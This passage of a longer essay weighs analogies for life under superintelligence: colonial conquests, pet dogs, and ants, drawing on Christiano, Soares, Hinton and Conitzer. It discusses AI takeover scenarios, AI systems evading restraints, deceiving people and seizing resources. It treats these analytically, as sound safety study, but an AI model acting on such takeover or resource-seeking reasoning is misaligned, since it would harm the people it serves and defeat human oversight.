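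The Spaniards used much the same weapons and methods in Florida as in Peru. One difference was that Florida had no emperor whose capture could paralyse a whole country. The Maya of the Yucatán peninsula had no single ruler either. The Spaniards began trying to conquer them in the 1520s, but the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Small forces did best against large, centralised states with resentful subjects. A modern country has a capital, a chain of command and shared computer networks, so in this respect it is more like the Inca empire than the Maya.

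### Sharman's case against European superiority

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman disputes the "military revolution" thesis, the larger story into which people fit these conquests. According to Kinkel's (2019) review of the book, the thesis holds that guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise ever larger and better trained armies, and then to build bureaucracies to manage them. Its supporters say that constant war made Europeans better at fighting than everyone else, and that this is how they came to dominate the world.

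Sharman answers that Europeans did not use those armies overseas. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features of the military revolution in Europe. Small, partly private bands of adventurers carried out most of the expansion. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, his main counterexample is North Africa, where the Portuguese and the Habsburgs did commit huge numbers of men and large sums of money, but failed. The Omanis also captured Portuguese Mombasa in 1698, despite its European-style fortress.

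He explains the successes in other ways. Disease helped the Europeans in the Americas. At sea, they won supremacy "by default" because local powers cared mostly about land, according to the publisher's summary of *Empires of the Weak* on the London Review Bookshop's website. On land in Asia and Africa, they found allies and, above all, deferred to strong rulers, who often let them keep a coastal port. RealClearBooks' *Asia Had the Upper Hand* (2019) argues that it is therefore a mistake to equate European expansion in Asia with the conquests in the Americas. It took Europeans centuries, until about 1750, to get a foothold in Asia.

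Sharman probably goes too far, because naval power and money gave Europeans real advantages in some places well before 1800. By the 1790s the British East India Company collected more revenue than any other power in India, and its command of the sea helped it annex the southern kingdom of Mysore. But he is persuasive about the earlier period, and his account is a better analogy for a new AI system than the story of Cortés. Like the modern engineer stranded in 1300, the Portuguese in Asia depended on hosts who, in many places, could have expelled them. They stayed by being useful and by not challenging anyone too strong. Europeans became dangerous to the great Asian states only much later.

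### Larger gaps, and two attempts to close them

By the end of the nineteenth century, Europeans clearly had better weapons. Two battles in northeast Africa, two and a half years apart, show how much this advantage mattered and what could offset it.

At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 Sudanese. Kitchener had modern artillery, river gunboats and Maxim machine guns, while most of the Sudanese carried swords or spears. More than 10,000 Sudanese died that morning, along with fewer than 50 of Kitchener's men. Of these cases, Omdurman comes closest to a modern army meeting a medieval one, and the modern army won easily despite being outnumbered two to one.

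Yet the same Sudanese movement had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer in 1883 and taken Khartoum in 1885. Both defeated forces had modern rifles and artillery, but the army of 1883 was badly trained and short of water, and the garrison of Khartoum was starving. Kitchener avoided such shortages by building a railway across the desert before he fought. As in Mexico, local recruits made up most of the winning side, with Egyptians and Sudanese forming about two-thirds of his army.

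The other battle took place at Adwa in northern Ethiopia on 1 March 1896. About 17,000 troops under Italian command attacked an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000. The emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying rifles and cannon from European suppliers, and Italy had provided some while it hoped to make him a client ruler. The Italian columns lost touch with one another during a night march, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, and estimates of Ethiopian deaths range from about 4,000 to 7,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

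Menelik also had a larger advantage in numbers and a more careless opponent, so comparing the two battles does not isolate the effect of weapons. But the casualties strongly suggest that the rifles mattered. At Omdurman more than 200 Sudanese died for every soldier Kitchener lost, whereas at Adwa the two sides' losses were of the same order of magnitude.

Menelik could buy his weapons because several European powers were competing for influence and were willing to sell to him. His purchases did not protect Ethiopia permanently. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, took the capital the following year and stayed until 1941. Adwa is an encouraging precedent for people who hope to use weaker AI systems under their control to defend themselves against a superintelligence, but the 1935 invasion shows that they would have to keep acquiring newer systems.

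In July 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan to demand that the country open itself to foreign ships. The Dutch, who had a trading post at Nagasaki, had told the Japanese government that Perry was coming. Japan gave way in 1854, and treaties later in the decade limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. After the Meiji Restoration, a change of regime in 1868, the new government did more than buy weapons. It sent senior ministers abroad to study Western institutions, hired thousands of foreign engineers and teachers, and introduced conscription. Japan defeated China in 1895. In 1905, fifty-two years after Perry's arrival, its navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima.

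This is the best evidence that a society can close a large gap of degree, and several conditions made it possible. The Americans mainly wanted trade and harbours, so Japan kept its own government. Japan could learn from several rival countries. Western technology kept advancing during those fifty-two years, but slowly enough that what a student learned in Europe was still useful when he came home. Humans facing a superintelligence might have none of these advantages, and technology advancing slowly enough for them to keep up is the least likely.

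### What a catalogue of precedents can prove

In January 2026, the economist James Miller published a much longer list of cases, which matches each of thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong with past events. The part on takeovers includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, as well as the Norman conquest of England, the British in Australia and the Manchu conquest of China. It also covers the East India Company, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, invasive rabbits and brown tree snakes, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. Miller, who wrote the list with extensive help from AI, wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend familiar patterns and are not fantasies.

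It succeeds at that, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that a small group can never take control of a much larger one, and Miller has plenty. It also helps that the cases work in different ways. The Bolsheviks occupied telephone exchanges and railway stations in one city. The East India Company started as a trading firm and acquired an army, tax revenues and courts over many years, and there was no single moment when anyone could have said it had taken over.

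A reader can learn almost nothing from a list of successful takeovers about how often such attempts succeed, so each additional case is little reason to think an AI takeover more likely. Suppose that in all of history small forces with a modest edge made 1,000 attempts to seize control of much larger societies. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, there would be ten successes, and if half succeeded, there would be 500. An author who wanted ten examples could find them either way. To estimate the success rate, somebody would have to list attempts regardless of how they ended and then count the successes.

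Miller's selection leaves out many cases that such a count would include. His entry on the European partition of Africa does not mention Adwa. He uses Meiji Japan as an example of a ruler's son reversing his father's policy, in a section on how institutions drift from their founders' aims. The cases are also not independent. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and both benefited from the same ships, horses and diseases, so their victories are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

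Even a complete count of past attempts would not show which ones resemble an AI takeover. Every human conqueror on the list had one body, needed sleep, and could think no faster than his opponents. If an AI system's freedom from these limits matters, its chance of success could be much higher than the historical rate. It could also be lower, because the conquerors could feed themselves from the land they took, while an AI system would need working power stations from the first day. The record therefore supports the limited conclusion that a force can take over a large society despite looking hopelessly small, if it has a decisive advantage and enough of the society's own members help it.

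### Ruling the defeated

After their victories at Tenochtitlan and Cajamarca, the Spaniards took decades to gain control of Mexico and Peru. When Tenochtitlan surrendered, there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, and two native states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were in a position to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the old empire continued for another 26 years, and Oxford University Press dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547. In Peru, the Spaniards captured the last Inca stronghold only in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca. For decades they collected tribute and labour through local nobles, because they had too few people and knew too little of the languages to do anything else.

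Kokotajlo has answered that the important date is when a people can no longer expel its invaders, rather than when the invaders gain full control. In his view the people has in effect lost by then, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This seems right, and it makes slow conquests more alarming, because the people living through one may not notice when they lose that ability. In July 1521 the allies of Cortés could still have ended his campaign by staying at home. It is much harder to say when they became unable to expel the Spaniards altogether, and they had little reason to consider the question at the time.

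An AI system may not face the same shortage of administrators. Spain had to send governors across an ocean and wait months for their letters. An AI system that could copy itself would have as many officials as it had the computers and electricity to run, all speaking the local language. It might still choose to rule through existing governments because people are used to obeying them, as the Spaniards did at first.

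### How the victors treated the defeated

The size of the gap between two societies did not determine how the stronger side behaved, since the worst treatment did not follow the most one-sided victories. After Adwa, where the two sides were fairly evenly matched, Menelik's Italian and Eritrean prisoners were equally helpless. He held the Italians for ransom and sent them home, but he had a hand and a foot cut off hundreds of the Eritreans, who had fought for Italy, because he regarded them as traitors.

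According to The Independent's *Forgotten anniversary*, the Spaniards' chief economic aim in Mexico was to use local people, in effect as slaves, to extract minerals and other wealth for Spain. The Tlaxcalans did better than most. They asked the Spanish Crown to exempt them from tribute and supported the request with a painted record of their alliance with Cortés, which University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes. The paintings showed them welcoming Cortés with turkeys and left out the battles. For the rest of the century they campaigned for recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic". Their past help gave them something to bargain with, but only because Spain had a king and courts that would hear such a claim and still wanted Tlaxcalan soldiers for its wars elsewhere.

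A far stronger society can leave a weaker one alone, as India does with the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. The island belongs to India and has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants, who hunt and fish with bows and spears and attack most people who land. India could easily occupy it, but a 1956 regulation protects the islanders, and the government forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. When islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, the police arrested none of them.

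Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, had no such protection. They numbered several thousand when the British founded a prison colony on their land in 1858. Disease and violence followed, and the Indian census of 1961 counted nineteen. The military gap in 1858 was smaller than the one between India and the Sentinelese today, but by 1956 the law and the opinions of lawmakers had changed.

The Sentinelese also benefit because nobody powerful has much use for their island. Great Nicobar, in the same Indian territory, lies close to a major shipping lane and is home to the Shompen, another small group who mostly avoid outsiders. In 2022 the Indian government gave environmental clearance for a container port, an airport and a new town there, partly on land it had set aside as a tribal reserve.

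## How people treat dogs

People have kept dogs for at least 14,000 years, longer than they have farmed. Dogs have never been able to overrule the households they live in, yet many have lived well. The comparison with dogs therefore appeals to people who expect AI to far outstrip humans but hope that life under it would be pleasant. It allows for a much wider gap between the two sides than the medieval comparison does, so it usually assumes that the stronger side is fond of the weaker one.

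### From Butler to Musk

The oldest version assumes that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them, rather than out of fondness. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter, Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which watches had descended from clocks. He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than in his present wild state. Machines depended on people to build, fuel and repair them, and to turn their remains into new machines. Butler argued that if humanity died out, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in the country died.

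Butler thought this protection would end once machines could reproduce by themselves, because they would no longer depend entirely on people. He thought that was a long way off, but noted that people already used machines to make machines and were eager to go further. His list of well-treated animals is also less comforting because it includes cattle and sheep, which people raise for meat. He claimed that eating meat had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away.

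Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If that is impossible, he says, our servitude has already begun. He was at least half joking, but he returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a writer in an imaginary country reports the same comfortable prediction and calls such a future "dishonourable".

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison in a 1987 interview. In the version that circulates today, as in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, he looks forward to a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adds that he is rooting for the machines. The full interview, Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon*, shows that this quote combines two separate answers. Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers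 depressed him. He made the remark about dogs later, after being asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. He said he could, and he thought machines would eventually become better than we are. He said he didn't know whether they would replace people.

In March 2015 Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a self-improving superintelligence would treat us like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky", according to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*. Tyson added that computers might breed the docile humans and eradicate the violent ones, according to Siegel's *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’* (2015). In the recording, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, the conversation then turns to what the machine is trying to maximise. If that were human happiness, it might kill the unhappy people and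 inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was pessimistic at first. Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak* quotes him wondering whether we would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and deciding to treat his own dog very well. By June 2015 he was more optimistic, and told a technology conference that robots would look after people much as people look after dogs, although this was hundreds of years away. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reports his reasoning that very intelligent robots would know they had to preserve nature, including us, and would help us because we were the "gods originally". IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* adds another reason, that the robots would realise they need us.

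The third reason is Butler's, and it would stop applying in the same way. The other two assume that a machine will respect nature or be grateful to its makers just because it is intelligent enough. But an ecologist and a property developer can agree about everything that lives in a marsh and still disagree about what to do with it.

### Why it might be good to be a pet

A better argument for the analogy is that a dog has to do very little to be safe. It can't understand vaccines, but its owner does and pays for them. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on their pets, most of which do no work. A dog has no vote, no weapon and nothing to sell. Even if most of the seven questions listed earlier have discouraging answers for dogs, a good answer to one of them, why the stronger side would care, can be enough to keep them safe.

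The affection seems real on both sides. In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants, rose in dogs and their owners when they looked into each other's eyes for a long time. Hand-raised wolves showed no such effect.

Dogs also far outnumber wolves. The world has an estimated 700 million to 1 billion dogs and about 200,000 to 250,000 wolves, or at least 2,800 dogs for every wolf. People wiped out wolves in Britain, Japan and most of the United States outside Alaska, largely to protect livestock. This is good reason to prefer the dog's position to the wolf's.

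A large population doesn't show that a species' members live well, however. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, but few people would say they live well. The history of wolves also limits the dog analogy, because humanity could end up in either animal's position. The same people, often in the same villages, doted on dogs and paid bounties for wolves because of how each affected human interests.

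### What breeding did to wolves

Domestication changes a population over many generations, as the stronger party influences, deliberately or not, which animals reproduce. The domestication of dogs may have begun by accident. On one common account, wolves that were less afraid of people fed on scraps near human camps and so raised more pups. Deliberate breeding came later, and most modern breeds date from the last two centuries.

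The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev showed how quickly selective breeding can make animals tamer. In 1959 he began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing only the tamest few per cent of males and up to a fifth of females in each generation. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters' hands. The foxes weren't fully wild at the start, because the farms had been breeding them for decades, but Belyaev changed their attitude to people within a few years, and they had no way of knowing he was doing it.

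Breeding dogs to live with people may also have made them less independent. Monique Udell, who studies animal behaviour, gave ten wolves raised by humans and twenty dogs a closed box with sausage inside. Eight of the wolves opened it within two minutes, but only one of the dogs did. The dogs spent more of their time looking at the nearby person. Looking to a person is sensible for an animal whose owner can open boxes, and the habit may reflect upbringing as well as genes. A species that lived with a helpful superior for a long time might come to behave in the same way.

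Breeders have often put dogs' looks ahead of their health. In 2022, researchers at the Royal Veterinary College found that English bulldogs were about twice as likely as other dogs to have at least one disorder in a given year, and about nineteen times as likely to have the breathing disorder that comes with a flat face. In a British survey published in 2010, vets had delivered 86% of bulldog litters by caesarean section, partly because the puppies' heads are so large. Butler thought machines would treat us kindly because they would need our help to reproduce. Most bulldogs now need that help too, but their dependence gives them no power over us.

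The people who did this to bulldogs loved the breed and wanted to strengthen the traits they liked in it. So Tyson's remark about breeding docile humans fairly summarizes what domestication involves, and even a kind keeper could do it.

### Life at the keeper's discretion

Most dogs are not pets in the sense Wozniak had in mind. Researchers commonly estimate that about three-quarters of the world's dogs roam and breed freely. Households feed many of these dogs, so the share that nobody keeps is smaller, and nobody has counted it well. A 2024 survey by the pet-food company Mars estimated that twenty countries had about 155 million homeless dogs, most of them on the streets.

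Life without an owner is hard for dogs, which are adapted to living beside people. Manabi Paul and her colleagues followed 364 free-ranging puppies in West Bengal, and only about a fifth were still alive at seven months. People contributed to more than half of the deaths, including by running the puppies over, poisoning them or taking them away.

A pet avoids most of these dangers, but its owner decides what it eats, when it goes out, whether it has puppies and usually when it dies. Most owners use this power well, but a dog can't choose its owner, and if the owner loses interest, it may end up in a shelter. American shelters killed roughly 330,000 dogs in 2024.

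Dogs depend on other people for whatever protection they have against bad owners. Neighbours report cruelty, inspectors take animals away and courts fine the owners, because enough people wanted laws against cruelty and could impose them on the rest. A single superintelligence would have no equals able to enforce such laws against it.

### How little care would be enough

If the outcome depends on whether the stronger party cares, it matters how much care is needed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has argued that an extremely small amount would be enough. His main opponent on this question is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They debated it in 2023 in the comments on two of Soares's posts.

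Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. He expects it to kill them for two reasons. It could use the energy in living things and in the sunlight they depend on, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. He accepts that humans still keep horses after engines replaced them, because some people like horses. He says an AI that liked having people around would spare them too, as long as it liked them more than anything it could make out of their atoms. But he thinks giving an AI even a little of this care is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

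Christiano replied with a guess that killing everyone would give an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from industrialising a little more slowly so that the Earth stayed habitable, and he put the delay at closer to a month than a year. If the system could use its resources for ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion of that time by waiting a month.

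He argued that at that price, even a faint preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain from killing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies readily spend far more than that on the natural environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argued that we can't count on a superintelligence to spare us just because it would lose little by doing so. He was answering people who want faster AI development and say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would lose it only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to the same fraction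 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. That fraction is $77.18, and Arnault will not send it to you just because he would never miss it.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks giving up very little is the same as giving up nothing. It is a much weaker answer to Christiano, whose argument assumes that the AI system cares slightly. Arnault also has a reason to refuse that the AI system doesn't. If he sent $77.18 to everyone on Earth who could ask on the same grounds, it would cost him more than $600 billion, whereas the AI system would have only one Earth to leave sunlight for. Arnault does sometimes give money away. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, his family and his company pledged 200 million euros towards rebuilding, more than a thousandth of $170 billion. But he chose the cathedral himself, and this is closer to what Soares and Christiano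 disagree about.

### Care of the right form

Christiano pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent species we have observed, and that they spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. One example is weak evidence, but it counts against being very confident that AI systems would spend less than a trillionth of theirs. He suspected that minds with many messy preferences would usually be at least a little kind. AI systems also learn from human writing and earn approval by being kind, so he saw no good reason to expect kindness from people but none from machines.

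Soares doubted that humans are kind in the sense the argument needs. He said he might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. A superintelligence with a slight interest in humans might likewise prefer to improve them. It might also grant their wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived the results. Another participant expected an AI system that valued something human-like to prefer an idealised version, which might hardly count as human.

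*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues more generally that an AI system has to care about us "in precisely the right way" before it gives us anything. It therefore rejects the idea, which people sometimes hold, that humans will get part of the future if engineers get human values partly right. Musk's dopamine-injecting machine cared about human happiness, but its care did not help the people it injected.

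Christiano thought this made ordinary helpfulness sound stranger than it is. If humans met a weaker species that could talk, and the creatures hated the help humans proposed, most people would drop the plan and try something else, especially if the creatures considered it equivalent to murder. Helping others normally includes some respect for their wish to run their own lives. Soares answered that the creatures might have inconsistent wishes, agree to each small step, and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

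The history of dog breeding supports Soares's view more than Christiano's. Each generation of breeders made a small change to animals they were fond of, and over enough generations wolves became bulldogs. But dogs could not object, which weakens the parallel. An AI system could ask us first, as Christiano's imagined helpers did.

Both men changed their views a little. Soares said the exchange had shifted him somewhat towards thinking that an AI system with badly chosen aims might warp existing people in some direction it preferred rather than kill them. Christiano at first found one opposing argument compelling. The argument was that evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to reason their way past it, whereas developers keep training an AI system as it becomes more capable, which might remove its kindness. On reflection, he thought this would happen only if kindness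 put the system at a disadvantage in training.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. A few days' delay could decide a war, even though it means almost nothing to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it. A later discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?* (2024), raises the related worry that tiny amounts of care would be the first thing to disappear if AI systems had to compete hard with one another.

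In the first week of September 1939, before any bombs had fallen on Britain, Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed, roughly a quarter of those in the city, according to the historian Hilda Kean. The government had not ordered this, but an official advisory body had told owners that killing a pet was kindest if they could not send it to the country. Many owners were presumably fond of their animals and chose a quick death for them because they expected food shortages and air raids.

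Commenters on Soares's post also disagreed about the odds. Ryan Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI system would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die. He called his first figures extremely rough, and nobody in the dispute had a method for producing better ones. Christiano is more convincing about the resources needed to spare humanity than about what AI systems will care about. Soares has good reasons to think that an AI system's care could take a harmful form, but not to be nearly certain that it will.

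### Hinton's mother and baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed a different relationship, that of a mother and her baby. He thought companies would fail to keep AI systems submissive, because much cleverer systems would find ways round any restraint and could manage us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. A baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, so he suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts.

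Giving a superintelligence a maternal instinct would address a weakness in the pet comparison. Owners generally want a dog to stay dependent, while most parents want a child to grow up and manage without them. Hinton also argued that the instinct might last even if a superintelligence could rewrite its own aims, because a mother who cares about her baby can see that it would suffer if she stopped caring, and so does not want to stop. He admitted that he did not know how engineers could create such an instinct.

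At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperative relationships between people and AI systems. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea, which is to build AI systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within fixed limits. Two of the limits he named were submission to humans and empathy. LeCun agreed with Hinton only in part, because Hinton expected submission to fail.

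Li's objection has some force even if the technical problem can be solved. A baby's control over its mother is narrow. It can get her to feed it at three in the morning, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Dogs have similar influence over people, so Hinton's example is less unusual than he suggested. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues reported in 2019 that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. People find the resulting expression hard to resist, and it gets dogs food and attention, but people still breed bulldogs with flat faces that often make it hard for them to breathe.

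Maternal care is also less dependable than the proposal assumes. It evolved because babies carry their mothers' genes, and humans and AI systems have no such link. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented how often human mothers without food or family support abandoned their newborns. The instinct can also be misdirected in birds. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. An AI system with a maternal instinct might similarly respond to whatever signs of human need it was trained to look for, which would again raise Soares's question about the form of the care.

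Hinton kept recommending the idea in interviews that autumn. But in December 2025 he told CNN that he was probably more worried than when he left Google in 2023, because AI had advanced faster than he expected, including at reasoning and at deceiving people. Progress in deception matters for his proposal because engineers would need to tell an AI system that cared about people from one that had learned to act as if it did.

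## How people treat ants and gorillas

Few people are fond of ants, so the comparison with ants lacks the comfort of the comparison with dogs. People often conflate its claim that a superintelligence could harm people as a side effect of doing something else with its claim that people could not understand what it was doing. Either can be true without the other. For example, a villager who loses his house when the government floods his valley for a reservoir understands what the dam is for. A vet's treatment can make a dog healthier even though the dog doesn't understand it.

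Gorillas and chimpanzees are clever, strong and closely related to us, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide. The comparison with them starts from this fact and requires neither of the earlier claims.

### Harm without hatred

Hawking gave his flooded anthill example in a Reddit question-and-answer session, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A biologist there objected that Hawking seemed to picture AI as a new species competing with humans for the same resources. Living things compete because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most, and the biologist saw no reason to think a machine would care about reproducing.

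Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals. But he expected a very intelligent AI to try to survive and gain resources, because both would make it more likely to achieve almost any goal. He credited this argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. People would suffer if the AI took resources they needed.

This explains why a machine might have a use for the land people live on, but not how much of that land it would use. An AI system that ran a country's railway timetable might benefit from a second data centre but hardly at all from its thousandth. The danger Hawking describes is greatest when an AI system has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve.

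The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris used ants in a 2016 talk. People do not hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told his audience. But when ants seriously get in the way of a human goal, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, lists the three assumptions from which Harris concludes that superintelligence is coming:

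- intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems;
- people will go on improving their intelligent machines;
- humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

None of Harris's three claims is about what the machine would want. Someone could accept them all and still expect it to look after people, so Harris relies on the ant analogy to suggest that it might not.

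People sometimes have qualms about killing ants. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also writes about AI risk, describes in *Killing the ants* how he and his housemates put off dealing with a growing number of ants in their house because they were reluctant to kill them. The most effective method was a sugary bait containing borax, which ants carry home and which slowly poisons the colony. The housemates discussed whether crushing the ants one by one would be kinder, and they never fully agreed, but they went ahead with the killing. Their concern for the ants delayed the killing but didn't prevent it, because they minded having ants in the kitchen more than they minded killing them.

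### Seven ways for humans to serve ants

The second claim, about understanding, is hard to illustrate directly because nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, avoids this problem by reversing the comparison. He supposes that ants had managed to align humans with the ants' interests, and asks what success would have looked like. He assumes that the ants' method works and that the humans are willing. "Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what the humans think is good for ants.

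His chapter, written for a 2026 book on AI ethics, consists largely of seven short memoirs by imaginary humans, each living under a different arrangement:

1. *Doing set tasks.* The humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, because no ant could ask for it. When a disease kills the ants in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work, not especially troubled.

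2. *Pursuing a reward.* The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the ants and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a good many ants before the humans kill it. The ants would be better off with no humans at all, but they cannot even form the idea of an anteater farm.

3. *Studying in spare time.* The humans may learn whatever they like, but they help the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, do nothing about it, and find that they have more free time as the ants die. Training an AI system to copy human demonstrations might have a similar result.

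4. *Only giving information.* The humans may tell the ants things but not act. They manage to convey where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the fungus spreads. Conitzer compares this to proposals for AI systems that only answer questions.

5. *Taking only familiar actions.* The humans may act on their own theories as long as the ants can recognise what they do. They steer infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal drug is too far beyond anything the ants could understand, so many colonies collapse.

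6. *Protecting what is sacred.* The humans may do anything except alter the anthill and the rest of the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and plan to move the Earth as the Sun ages, all to keep ants safe. The ants stay exactly as they are, even if they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different anthills.

7. *Working out what ants would want.* A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would choose if they understood what humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that a few ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

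The second memoir resembles a familiar kind of warning about AI, in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal with terrible results. Readers of those stories can usually see where the designers went wrong. The ants could not see what went wrong even afterwards, and Conitzer thinks people might likewise never learn what had happened to them.

A different difficulty, raised in his last memoir, is that an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what ants would want from a spaceship. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

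In four of the seven memoirs, the humans help only in ways that ants can understand, and disease kills the ants. In the other three, the humans have more freedom and the ants lose any real say in what happens. People who want a superintelligence to be very useful and to stay under human direction could likewise have to choose between the two.

The choice is less stark for creatures that can judge results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, because patients could tell that it reduced pain and fever. If ants could compare treated colonies with untreated ones, they could approve the antifungal without understanding it. People can run such trials, and could use them to check many of a superintelligence's proposals. As with the smith's air conditioner, this works only for things that people can safely try first. It would also fail if people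 measured the wrong thing, as ants would if they counted dead anteaters.

### Systems that fall short of superintelligence

Many of the arrangements in the memoirs correspond to methods that alignment researchers are working on. Conitzer doubts that so many talented people have simply made a mistake, and suggests that they often have in mind something less powerful than an AI that is to us as we are to ants. He describes five possibilities:

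- *An AI that is not much further ahead.* It beats people at everything, but a gifted person could almost reach its level in any one subject after a lifetime of study. People could still usefully take part in decisions.
- *An AI with special abilities.* It is vastly better than people at some things and worse at others. It might rapidly release an organism that killed everyone, even if it could not keep itself running for more than a year afterwards.
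- *A shallow imitator.* It copies people extremely well, with advantages in speed and scale, but makes odd mistakes that suggest it doesn't really understand. It might do its damage gradually, by wearing away something that society depends on.
- *An AI that can build a more powerful AI.* It is not superintelligent itself, and might help people align its successor, although it would probably be almost as much in the dark as they are.
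- *An AI that lacks human experience.* It understands physics and neuroscience far better than we do, but has no idea what it is like to be a person, so people would still have something to tell it.

Conitzer finds the special abilities more realistic than the small lead. He gives two reasons to doubt a small lead. Humans appeared very recently, so it would be surprising if they were already near the top, and physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because engineers use quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips. People can use a theory and check its predictions very precisely without being able to picture what it describes, which is more understanding than an ant has of an antifungal drug.

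For the ant-sized gap, he suggests that alignment may be "philosophy-complete". He adapts the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve every other problem in the class. Aligning a superintelligence really well would then require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and fill in whatever its designers left out, although people might not like what it found. If there are none, the designers' mistakes would be harder to correct.

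When computer scientists cannot solve such a problem efficiently in general, they often find methods that work well enough in practice, and Conitzer hopes the same may be possible here. He mainly wants researchers to specify which sort of AI their methods are for. A method that fails in the memoirs may work well on a shallow imitator, which could still be dangerous.

### The gorilla problem

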